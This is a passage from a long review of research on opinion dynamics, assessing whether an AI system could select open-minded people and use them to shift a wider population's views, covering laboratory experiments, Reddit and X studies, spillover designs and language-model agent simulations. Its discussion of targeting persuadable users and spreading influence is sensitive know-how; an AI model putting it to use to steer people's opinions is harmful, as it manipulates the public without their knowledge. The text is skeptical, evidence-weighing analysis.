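| Pull only | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Sharp cut-off at 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
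| Gradual decline around 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Attraction, then repulsion beyond 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

### Experiments with facts, inkblots and circles

In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6, saw one other person's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the participant's first answer, so if you think a river is 2,000 km long and someone else says 3,000, the distance is 0.5.

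People kept their answer in 53 per cent of the 885 cases, compromised in 43 per cent and adopted the other answer in 4 per cent. Those who compromised moved 40 per cent of the way on average. When the distance between the two answers was below 0.3, most people kept their own and often became more confident in it. Influence was strongest at distances between about 0.3 and 1.1, and weakened beyond that.

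Confidence mattered as well as the distance between answers. Most people who were surer than their partner kept their answer, but people usually compromised with a much more confident partner, even when the two answers were very far apart. Confidence also matters when there is no right answer. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), participants gave opinions about inkblots, and the more confident they were, the less often they switched to an opinion promoted in comments.

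Little data supports the fading of influence at large distances, which looks like a confidence bound. At most about 120 of the 885 cases involved a distance above 1.2. These cases are also unusual because of how Moussaïd and colleagues measured distance. An answer lower than the participant's own could never be more than 1 away, because quantities such as lengths cannot be negative, so every very distant answer was more than double the participant's own. Participants may have dismissed such answers as mistakes, whereas wanting a carbon tax twice as high as someone else does is not obviously a mistake.

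*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that in earlier estimation experiments, the average weight people gave to others' estimates grew in proportion to the distance from their own. This agrees with Moussaïd and colleagues' finding that people give little weight to answers very close to theirs, but contradicts their finding about distant answers, for which Moussaïd and colleagues had the fewest cases.

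*Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) replaced questions with an online game, which 257 people played 3,760 times in total. Players searched for a hidden dot. A blue circle gave reliable information about the dot's location and represented the player's own opinion. A red circle represented a rumour, and a traffic light showed whether it had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being reliable. Players then drew their own circle.

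When the red and blue circles clearly overlapped, players' shifts broadly followed a model of rational updating, although the model explained only 14 per cent of the variation. When the circles were further apart, players seemed to choose between staying with the blue circle, moving to the red one and settling somewhere in between. On average they moved 44 per cent of the way to a distant rumour that was probably reliable, but only 13 per cent of the way to one that was probably unreliable. A confidence bound that depends on distance alone can't produce this difference. But players had no personal attachment to the blue circle, as people do to their political opinions.

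### Experiments with opinions

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, came closer to the situation in the models. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students in Groningen gave opinions from 0 to 100 on issues without a factual answer, and then saw one other person's opinion. Over 617 exchanges, the estimated shift towards the other opinion at distance $d$ was

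$$-4.35 + 0.34\,d - 0.0009\,d^2,$$

where the last term was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This gives a shift of about 2 points at a distance of 20, 10 points at 50 and 17 points at 80. If everyone had a confidence bound of 25 points, nobody would have moved at the two larger distances.

A second experiment, with 100 students and 850 exchanges, gave a less regular curve. When participants knew only the other person's opinion, the estimated shift was about 6 points at a distance of 30, 7 at 50 and 16 at 80. Influence may weaken at middle distances, but this isn't a cut-off.

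In the second experiment, 58 per cent of participants did not change their opinion at all after first seeing the other person's. Under the HK rule, they would have been too far from the other person's opinion to respond. But in the same condition, they had started an average of 23 points away from it, while those who moved towards the other opinion had started an average of 37 points away.

These results may not extend to bitter disputes, because Takács and colleagues avoided topics on which people might give the socially acceptable answer, and that probably excluded some of the questions that divide the public most. If the results did hold for public disputes, an operator would not need an open-minded minority, because the most distant views would move people furthest. Disputes would then have to last for some other reason, such as people seldom hearing the other side.

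### What a sharp cut-off gets right and wrong

People often ignore an opinion completely instead of moving a little towards it, and a sharp cut-off captures this. Its main flaw is that whether a person ignores an opinion depends only on its distance from their own. It also treats two almost identical opinions very differently. With a bound of 0.25, a person gives full weight to an opinion 0.249 away and none to one 0.251 away, and few people are likely to be that consistent.

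Smooth curves avoid this problem. They also remove some of the extreme sensitivity of the models, such as the campaign that convinced ten voters or four depending on rounding errors. However, a smooth curve for a whole population doesn't show that individuals lack sharp bounds. Suppose everyone has a sharp bound, and these bounds are evenly spread from 0 to 1. At distance $d$, a share $1-d$ of people still respond. If they move a fraction $w$ of the way, the average shift is

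$$w\,d\,(1-d),$$

which rises smoothly until $d$ is 0.5 and then falls. The Groningen results are hard to reconcile even with this mixture, because the average shift there was larger at 80 points than at 50.

Some researchers drop the cut-off. In argument-based models, which *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) set out to test, people exchange arguments and can give more credit to those that fit what they already think. Someone whose opinion is far from theirs may still influence them somewhat with a good argument.

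*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of these curves. It fits a straight line, a sharp cut-off, a smooth cut-off, a curve with repulsion and a free-form curve to 15 datasets. It also allows for the fact that data usually don't record which of several opinions a person paid attention to, or whether the person responded at all.

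Allowing for unseen attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, typically by far more than the choice of curve did. On more than half of the datasets, it also changed whether influence appeared to follow a straight line. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier argument that apparent confidence bounds may come from people who are sure of their answer and would ignore anyone. The shape of the curve is therefore still uncertain, whether it is the straight line from Groningen or the fading that Moussaïd and colleagues found.

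### Whether distant views push people away

If distant opinions push people away, an operator's badly aimed content does harm instead of just being wasted.

The idea that distant views repel people is old. Takács and colleagues cite research from 1957 on a "boomerang effect", in which a message from someone with very different views moves listeners further from that person's position. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of social media users as evidence that unfiltered exposure to the other side's extreme views can backfire.

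But many of the older experiments had a flaw. Participants often saw the views of an opposing group together with those of more extreme members of their own group. If they then moved away from the opponents, they may have been following their own side.

Takács and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant one opinion at a time. In the second experiment, participants moved away from the other opinion in only 7.4 per cent of exchanges. In those exchanges they had started 23 points from it on average, so they were not reacting to unusually distant views. Some of these moves were probably noise, since any change by someone who already agrees exactly with the other person is a move away.

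The experiment also tested whether people shift their opinions away from those they dislike. Some participants learned that their partner had defected in a cooperation game or had chosen to send them an unfriendly message. In this condition, 8.7 per cent moved away from their partner's opinion, and the average shift did not differ reliably. But the partners' average likeability fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, and the published version of the study, *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, acknowledges that participants may not have disliked them.

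In the game by Adams and colleagues, players moved away from the red circle in 23 per cent of games, and did so about as often when the circles overlapped as when they were far apart. Many of these shifts were tiny, probably because players were trying to copy the blue circle and missed slightly. Of the 68 shifts larger than 50 pixels, 31 came from the 8 per cent of games in which the rumour was close but unreliable. In those games, players may have moved away because they distrusted the rumour and thought it made that area a worse place to look, rather than because of its distance.

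Social media data can also make repulsion appear where there is none, as Thompson and colleagues explain. Suppose a person at 0.5 follows three accounts, at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but reads only the first and moves to 0.55. The three accounts average 0.33, so a researcher who assumes the person read them all would conclude that the accounts pushed the person away.

None of these experiments put people in contact with a group they were in serious conflict with. Flache, Loseva and Rotte (2026) simulated such contact in *When Contact Backfires and When It Does Not*. In their model, a person's feelings towards another group depend on encounters with its members and on the influence of people in their own group, and relationships change over time. Contact sometimes improved feelings and sometimes worsened hostility. Entrenched xenophobia could limit the growth of hostility between groups, because it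 reduced the number of bad encounters or split the groups internally.

These simulations model feelings about groups, not positions on an issue, and they can't show how often contact backfires in reality. But they suggest why a backfire might not appear in an experiment with anonymous strangers, where participants have no friends on their own side who react to the encounter.

The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that distance alone repels people. Distrust or group hostility may well repel them, however, and an AI system that selects people for persuasion could provoke distrust.

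### Estimating openness from online behaviour

An operator can't put everyone through a laboratory experiment, so it would have to infer openness from what people do online. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Change my Mind* with about 1.1 million users of r/politics, a large Reddit forum for US politics, from May 2018 to December 2019. They trained a text classifier on pro-Trump and anti-Trump forums and scored each user's posts from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump). They measured a user's opinion each month as the average score of that month's posts.

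Their algorithm then estimates the confidence bound that best explains how a user's opinion changed by the following month. Suppose a user at 0.30 exchanged comments with people at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and was at 0.46 a month later. The algorithm starts with the nearest contact and moves the user halfway towards each one in turn, which gives 0.35, 0.475 and 0.69. The second value is closest to 0.46, so the algorithm treats the user as having been influenced by the first two people but not the third. The estimated bound is the distance from the user's starting opinion to the second person's, 0.30.

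Most of the estimated bounds were below 0.2, but some were close to 1. Individual users' estimates varied little from month to month. The argument about AI depends on roughly this mixture of a closed-minded majority and a few very open people whose openness is a stable trait.

The estimates are sensitive to errors in scoring posts, though. If an error put the same user at 0.36 the next month, the estimated bound would be 0.10, and if it put them at 0.60, the estimate would be 0.60. Such errors are likely because the classifier was right only 82.9 per cent of the time in tests, although averaging over many posts should reduce them.

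The algorithm also can't recognise a user whom nobody influenced. It gives that possibility the maximum error of 1, so almost any other explanation fits better. If a user at 0.5 replies to one person at 0.9 and doesn't change their mind, the algorithm estimates the user's bound at 0.4, so someone who argues with distant opponents and never gives way would look open-minded.

Pansanella and colleagues also had no estimate for 40 to 50 per cent of users each month, because those users had no contacts that month or did not post in the next one. Luan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Reddit study, later wrote that it gave only limited support to the idea that users update their opinions as bounded-confidence models predict.

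They therefore studied whom people interact with rather than how opinions change. They used the Reddit data, Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, and networks of Twitter followers around six political topics, including abortion and gun control. For each user, they measured the range of opinions among the people the user replied to or followed, and compared it with the range for randomly chosen contacts.

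The real ranges were narrower, with a $d$ of about 0.6 in both the Reddit and the vaccination data. A stricter comparison chose random contacts from a range as wide as the user's own. On Reddit, 56 to 60 per cent of users had a closer most distant contact than in this comparison, against about 50 per cent expected by chance. Among Twitter followers, the figure was generally above 70 per cent.

Users at the extremes of the Reddit and vaccination debates tended to have contacts further towards the mainstream than towards the fringe. Much of this pattern also appeared in the random comparison, since there are more moderates to talk to. If some of it does reflect tolerance, a single bound per person is too simple. Someone might consider views up to 0.3 away on one side of their own but only 0.1 on the other, so an operator would have to know which side to approach them from.

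Researchers can also infer the rules of influence directly from changes in opinion. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) does so with a year of social media data. But its model allows only two positions, so it can't measure how influence depends on the distance between opinions.

### Choosing, being influenced and being shown

Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people. Suppose a user is at 0.3 and everyone they follow is between 0.2 and 0.4. At least three different histories could have led to this, and each has different implications for an operator who wants to show the user an opinion at 0.6:

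| What happened | What content at 0.6 might do |
|---|---|
| The user was always at 0.3 and chose to follow similar people | They would not look for it, but it might persuade them if they saw it |
| The user started at 0.5 and moved towards the people they followed | They have changed their mind before and might do so again |
| The platform never showed the user anyone further away | Nobody knows, because the user has never seen such an opinion |

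In all three cases, the user's contacts have a range of 0.2, but we can't tell from that range how far away an opinion can be and still influence the user. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate users' own choices from the platform's filtering or a shortage of people with distant views. They think algorithms mostly amplify existing preferences, which is plausible, but they can't test it with their data.

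Following users over time would show which one had moved from 0.5, but not why. In the Reddit data, opinions shifted away from the Republican side around the November 2018 congressional elections. The estimated bounds also rose then, especially among Republicans, whom Pansanella and colleagues describe as seeming somehow more open-minded. But if the elections themselves moved people's opinions, the algorithm would have counted the change as the influence of the people they had been talking to, and estimated a higher bound as a result.

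Replies are also an unreliable sign of open-mindedness, because people reply to opponents to attack them as well as to learn from them. An operator who relied on data about feeds and replies would therefore miss open-minded people whose feeds happened to be narrow, and would select argumentative people who often engage with the other side but never change their minds.

A platform could better identify open-minded users by randomly varying how far the opinions it shows them are from their own, but ordinary fluctuations in users' opinions would hide much of the effect. On Reddit, 30 to 40 per cent of users moved between the Republican, neutral and Democratic categories from one month to the next without any such test. Many closed-minded users would therefore seem to have responded to the opinions they were shown.

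### How many of the selected people are open-minded

Even a fairly good classifier would select mostly the wrong people if open-minded people are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of a population of 10,000 are open-minded, and a classifier finds 80 per cent of them but also wrongly selects 10 per cent of everyone else:

| | Open-minded | Not open-minded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
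| Not selected | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 people selected, or about 30 per cent, are open-minded. In general, if a share $p$ of people are open-minded, and the classifier selects a share $s$ of them and a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of correct selections is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

The classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. The classifier labels 89.5 per cent of the population correctly, but a program that labelled everyone closed-minded would be correct for 95 per cent and find no open-minded people.

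Even if the classifier found all 500 open-minded people, the proportion of correct selections would rise only to 34 per cent. Wrongly selecting 2 per cent of the others, rather than 10 per cent, would instead raise it to 68 per cent. Two tests, each with the original error rates, would leave 320 open-minded people and 95 others, making 77 per cent of selections correct, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. Someone who is polite but not persuadable might well pass both.

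The effect of these errors depends on how the wrongly selected people react. If they have sharp confidence bounds and the content is too far from their opinions, they ignore it, and the operator has wasted some effort but still reached 400 open-minded people. But if the open-minded people move by 0.10 and the others don't move, the average shift among those selected is only 0.03, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the content was too weak and make it more forceful.

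The 950 wrongly selected people can cancel the benefit if they move away from the content. An average move of 0.042 away would offset a move of 0.10 towards it by the 400 open-minded people. The benefit would also disappear if 42 per cent of the 950 moved away by 0.10 each. Fewer than 9 per cent of the Groningen participants moved away after first seeing the other opinion. At that rate, about 80 of the 950 would move away, and the campaign would still do more good than harm among those it reached.

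The margin is much smaller if open-minded people are rarer. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, the same classifier selects 80 of them and 990 others. A bad reaction from 8 per cent of the others would then cancel the gain. That is about the rate in Groningen, where the topics were mild and nobody was trying to steer the participants.

Under the HK rule, a bad reaction can also spread further than a good one, because closed-minded people are usually surrounded by others who listen to them. Suppose ten closed-minded people are at 0.15, and content meant for someone else pushes one of them to 0.05. The other nine still hear that person, and in the next round all ten move to 0.14. C is alone at 0.525 and could move just as far towards either camp without changing anyone else's opinion.

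## Whether the effect reaches people who were not shown the content

Premise 4, that the receptive group changes the minds of people who never saw the content, holds in some simulations and fails in others. To test it outside simulations, researchers have to change what some people see and then measure the effect on people who didn't see it. Most experiments on social media feeds change what some people see but don't measure the effect on anyone else.

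### What changing a feed does to the person who sees it

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that passed the posts in their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra flagged posts to the feeds of others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

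On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Either true effect could plausibly be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after the experiment, so they can't tell how long the change lasted. They also measured feelings about a party, not opinions on a contested question.

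They recorded what participants passed on, but did not directly measure the effect on anyone else. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how often participants reposted, or how many posts and replies they wrote. The tone of those posts may still have changed, but the surveys did not cover the people who read them.

A longer experiment on X did change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

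Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. This resembles the hysteresis in the models, because a temporary change in content led to a lasting change in who hears whom. It supports premise 5 more than premise 4, since the new links brought opinions to the participants rather than from them to others.

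Experiments with YouTube videos found much smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the design of the first three, which included over 125,000 altered recommendations. Participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a copy of YouTube, choosing each new video from four suggestions. For some participants, most suggestions shared the slant of the last video, while for others, half supported it and half opposed it.

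The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues caution that their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible groups. The results therefore don't rule out a larger effect on members of a receptive group. Each participant used the copied site alone, so they could not influence anyone else there.

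### Groups whose members never met

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024, published in full in 2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen measured agreement within groups as well as individual opinions. Nearly 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 995 others gave an opinion on each topic, read three of the posts and gave their opinion again. The study compared five rules for choosing the posts, and each person saw posts chosen by only one of them.

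A "bridging" rule favoured posts that liberals and conservatives had upvoted about equally. A personalised rule, meant to resemble current platforms, showed people the posts their own side liked most. On three topics without a factual answer, such as whether public bathrooms should be gender neutral, bridging led to more agreement than the personalised rule in 65 per cent of comparisons between groups. But it led to more agreement than randomly chosen posts in only 35 per cent, so a platform would have done better to pick posts at random on these topics.

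Another rule showed people posts that the other side valued and their own side had passed over. On three forecasting questions, groups' average forecasts were more accurate under this rule than with random posts in 67 per cent of comparisons. Showing everyone the posts with the most votes did better still.

Burton and colleagues formed these groups by drawing 10,000 random samples of 100 from the roughly 200 people who had seen each rule's posts, then calculated how opinion in each sample had changed. A smaller spread of opinion means that readers had moved closer together without hearing from one another, as in the model of Lanzetti and colleagues.

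Sampling groups of 100 also makes small effects look large, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out within each group. The 65 per cent corresponds to a $d$ of 0.53 between groups, but only about 0.04 between people if one treats the change in spread as an average over individuals. With 200 people per rule, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

### Why assigning individuals hides spillover

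An ordinary experiment gives content to randomly chosen people and compares them with the rest. Let $Y(1,s)$ be the average opinion of people who see the content when a share $s$ of their community sees it, and $Y(0,s)$ the average opinion of those who don't. The experiment estimates

$$Y(1,s) - Y(0,s),$$

whereas spillover is

$$Y(0,s) - Y(0,0).$$

The last term is the average opinion in a community where nobody saw the content. An experiment inside a single community has no such comparison.

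If the people in the experiment know each other, spillover makes the content look weaker than it is. Suppose the content moves those who see it by 0.10, and they move everyone else by 0.08. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 0.02. If spillover were complete, the comparison would show no effect. For example, only C had seen the content when steering brought all five people to agreement at 0.74, so comparing C with the other four then would have shown no difference.

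If the participants are strangers scattered across a country, the comparison gives a fair estimate of the content's direct effect, because any spillover goes to friends and relatives outside the study. Burton and colleagues point out that field experiments on social media usually can't rule out that some people in the control group see the altered content through their contacts.

Researchers can measure spillover to people who were not shown the content by randomising whole communities rather than individuals. If they also vary the share of people in each community who see the content, they can separate its direct effect from the spillover and find out how large the exposed group must be to influence the rest. Statisticians call this a randomised saturation design.

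The design usually relies on spillover staying inside each community. Lu, Shi and Ding, in *Estimating within-cluster and between-cluster spillover effects in randomized saturation designs*, give the example of cash transfers in rural Kenya, whose effects can cross village boundaries through markets and travel. Online contacts cross community boundaries even more easily. If some of the effect reaches the communities that received nothing, comparing them with the communities that received the content will usually understate spillover.

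### A campaign that targeted 20 or 80 per cent of voters

Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues used such a design in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections (*Mass Political Information on Social Media*). In the last week of the campaign, a non-partisan organisation ran Facebook ads about irregularities in municipal spending. The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have 0, 20 or 80 per cent of their electorate targeted. They also randomly chose which neighbourhoods within each municipality would get the ads.

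The ads had the clearest effect where they reported good news, meaning that the local government had few or no irregularities. In those municipalities, the governing party's vote share rose as follows compared with municipalities without ads:

| Share of the electorate targeted | Neighbourhoods that got the ads | Other neighbourhoods in the same municipality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 3 percentage points | negligible |
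| 80% | 7 to 8 percentage points | almost as large |

An experiment that compared only neighbourhoods within the same municipality would have ranked the two campaigns in the wrong order. It would have found an effect of 2 to 3 points for the smaller campaign and very little for the larger one, because the larger campaign affected neighbourhoods that were not shown the ads as well as those that were. Comparison with municipalities that had no ads revealed this spillover.

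Conversation or coordination between voters probably also explains much of the rise in the governing party's vote share inside the targeted neighbourhoods. Only about 15 per cent of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of an ad. If nobody else had changed their vote, about half of those viewers would have had to switch to the governing party to raise its share by 7 or 8 points. It is hard to believe that a 26-second video persuaded so many of them. Enríquez and colleagues also found larger effects where more residents were friends with each other on Facebook, and no sign that politicians or news outlets had reacted to the campaign.

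This is the best evidence so far that political content on social media can move people who were not shown it. Whether it supports the case for a small group depends on whether one counts the people targeted or the people who watched. Spillover was substantial when the ads targeted 80 per cent of the electorate and negligible at 20 per cent, which suggests that a small receptive group would achieve little outside its own circle. But only about 12 per cent of adults watched the ads in the first case and 3 per cent in the second, so in the first case a fairly small minority of viewers did move a much larger population.

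The ads differed from the content in the AI argument in other ways. They gave checkable facts instead of taking a side in a dispute. The outcome was a vote, and some people may have voted for a party because they expected their neighbours to, without changing their own opinion of it. Nobody chose the viewers for their openness, and people who stop to watch an ad about municipal accounts may be unusually interested in politics.

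Experiments with smaller campaigns give mixed results. Enríquez and colleagues describe one in rural Benin that also varied the share of people reached, up to 4.5 per cent. Reaching more people strengthened the effect of civics training but not the effect of information about politicians' performance.

They also cite American laboratory and survey experiments in which people passed on what they had learned from partisan media. In politically like-minded groups, the effect on listeners could be as large as the effect on the original audience. This fits C's role in the five-person example, where C can move A and B only while staying close to them. But bringing the camps together also requires influence across the gap between them, which can't be tested by studying talk among like-minded people.

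### A direct test of premise 4

To test the AI argument directly, researchers would need three groups of communities, such as towns or online forums whose members mostly talk to one another. In the first group, they would show AI-selected content to the 5 per cent of members who seemed most open-minded. In the second, they would show it to the same number of randomly chosen members, and in the third, they would show it to nobody. They would then survey only people who had not seen the content.

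If those people had moved further in the first group than in the last, the content's effect would have spread to them. Comparing the first two groups would show whether choosing open-minded people had helped. It would also be worth adding a fourth group in which moderately open people see the content, because Schawe and Hernández's simulations suggest that such people may stay in touch with the closed-minded for longer.

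The number of communities matters much more than the number of people surveyed, because neighbours tend to hold similar opinions. Suppose each group has 50 communities, the researchers survey 100 people in each community, and differences between communities account for 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The 5,000 people in each group then provide only as much information as about 840 unrelated people. The experiment would have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a spillover of about 0.14 standard deviations.

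That is a larger effect than seven weeks of X's algorithm had on the people who saw it. To detect a spillover of 0.03, researchers would need about 1,000 communities per group, although surveying the same people before and after would reduce that number. Even a large experiment could therefore miss a small spillover. If spillover depends on a threshold, as in the models, most communities might not change while a few change a great deal, so researchers would need to look at the whole distribution of changes across communities as well as the average.

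### Networks of language models

Because experiments like this are slow and expensive, researchers have started using artificial populations in which a language model plays each person. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), who tested changes to a social media platform this way, argue that language models can represent reasoning, interpretation and dialogue better than simple rules can. A researcher can choose which simulated people see the content and record what happens to all the others.

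In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran networks of 1,000 language-model agents, mostly with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each agent held one of five positions on an issue, from left to right. In every round, it gave reasons for its position, chose whether to talk to a contact or a random stranger, wrote a message to persuade that agent, and updated its own position after reading the messages it received.

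The agents split into camps. The neutral share fell from 40 per cent at the start to 22.5 per cent on party support, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. Agents also increasingly talked to others on their own side. When Piao and colleagues used random or fixed networks in place of the ones the agents had built, one camp came to dominate instead.

They then tried five ways of reducing the division once it had formed. Showing agents only moderate messages from the other side changed opinions by about 2 per cent. Adding neutral influencers, who sent the same message to everyone, reduced polarisation by 8.8 per cent. Instructing the agents to be open to persuasion by diverse opinions worked best, reducing polarisation by 11.8 per cent.

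No operator can give that instruction to people. It widens the confidence bounds by command, but the difficulty in the AI argument is finding people whose bounds are already wide. The interventions also acted on the population in general, so they do not show whether a small group can move the rest. In a separate test, Piao and colleagues varied the share of 100 agents given confirmation bias, and polarisation rose with that share. This comes closer to a saturation design, but they measured polarisation across the whole population, including the agents they had changed.

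The agents' behavior also depended on quirks of the language model. The 2025 preprint *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* describes a supposedly neutral agent that declared strong support for the Democratic Party. Right-leaning agents were the most likely to contradict themselves and change sides, which gave the left-leaning camp an advantage. When the researchers told agents to check their own consistency, the two camps came out balanced.

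The published title leaves out "human-like". According to a summary of the published paper, Piao and colleagues treat the results of their interventions as hypotheses and say further work must establish how closely the agents match people.

### Conformity and tipping points

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured what happens to agents that nobody has changed. They had a group of 50 copies of a language model choose between two opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others had chosen and then chose for itself. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

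Let $m$ be the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures their own preference, with positive values favouring the first opinion. When $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the others support the second opinion, that falls to 6 per cent.

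A large group of such agents can therefore settle on an opinion that each of them would usually reject. In the formula's large-group limit, this is possible only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the size of $h$ is below

$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta$ at 2, the limit is about 0.27. A preference of 0.2 for the first opinion is too weak to overturn an established majority for the second, which stays at about 94 per cent. With a preference of 0.3, the group returns to the first opinion.

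De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that always supported one side, and later removed them. In one group, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary agents to an opinion they would not have reached from an even split, and the ordinary agents kept it after the stubborn ones were removed. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's preference was too strong.

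This is spillover, because the ordinary agents were only told what others had chosen. It is also an example of the hysteresis that premise 5 would need. But the process has little in common with the one in the AI argument. The stubborn agents won because there were so many of them, and the 35 in the successful example made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. They did not have to stay close to anyone's opinion, because the ordinary agents responded to the size of the majority and had only two positions to choose from.

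Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can strengthen their individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. These effects changed with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. A result from 50 agents may not hold for 5,000 copies of the same model, let alone for people.

### People among simulated users

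Some researchers test a simulation's predictions about how people respond by putting real people into the simulated population. Donkers and Ziegler (2025) built a simulated social network for *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, in which a formula controlled each agent's opinion and a language model wrote its posts. Each agent moved towards opinions within a certain distance of its own and away from more distant ones.

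In simulations without people, completely separated camps became less extreme than camps with moderate contact. This follows at least partly from the formula, which pushes agents away from distant opinions that separated agents seldom meet, and that weakens the result as a warning against bringing camps together. Takács and colleagues found little sign of such repulsion in their experiments with people.

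Donkers and Ziegler then placed 122 people in simulated discussions. Participants easily noticed that the polarised discussions were more emotional ($g$ of 1.53, a measure similar to $d$) and less uncertain. The discussions also changed participants' opinions, partly in a way the formula did not include. People seemed to react to the general climate of a discussion without consciously weighing particular messages.

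This kind of test can find mistakes in a simulation, as it did here, but it can't measure spillover between people because all of a participant's contacts are artificial. To measure that, researchers would have to show the content to some participants and have others talk only to those participants.

### Why agreement between simulations is weak evidence

Bounded-confidence models and networks of language models can both produce camps, and in both, greater openness can bring the camps closer together. This similarity does not confirm that people behave in the same way, because the two kinds of simulation are not independent evidence. Language models have learned from text that includes descriptions of echo chambers and political hostility, so an agent that plays a partisan may be reproducing what people have written about partisans. Researchers also know what polarisation looks like, and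 may adjust their prompts or formulas until it appears.

Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that spillover from a small group exists among people, and that a simulation produces spillover 90 per cent of the time if it exists and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't, because many invented rules also produce it. One positive simulation raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent. A second raises it to 69 per cent if it is independent of the first, but adds nothing if it shares all the first one's assumptions. A positive result from a field experiment that detects real spillover 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time would raise the probability from 50 to 94 per cent.

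Experiments with artificial populations don't reliably produce the same result, either. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites debates in which language models moved towards agreement, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents polarised. The agents in those debates had no distinct personalities and no network structure, so the outcomes may differ because of how the researchers set up the populations.

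Comparisons with people give a further reason for caution, particularly about networks. Hashemi and Macy (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* that language-model agents tend to associate with similar agents, as people do, but that their toxic posts follow different patterns from people's. When individual and collective interests conflict, people usually cooperate more if they keep the same contacts than if everyone mixes freely. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) found in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* that language models tended to do the opposite.

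Those were older models, and cooperation is not the same as persuasion. But premise 4 is about how people who know one another influence each other, and giving the models a fixed set of contacts changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. For that premise, the Mexican experiment is stronger evidence than any of these artificial populations, even though it covers a single election and did not select people for being open-minded.

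## When the AI has a slant, learns from its own effects, or serves a hostile operator

In the five-person steering example, the AI system showed content only to C, had no slant of its own, and knew everyone's opinion without having to learn it. Real systems rarely meet these conditions. Language models also rewrite and explain posts for other people, platforms retrain their systems on behaviour those systems have already influenced, and somebody has to decide what opinion C should end up with.

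### An AI system that edits everyone's posts

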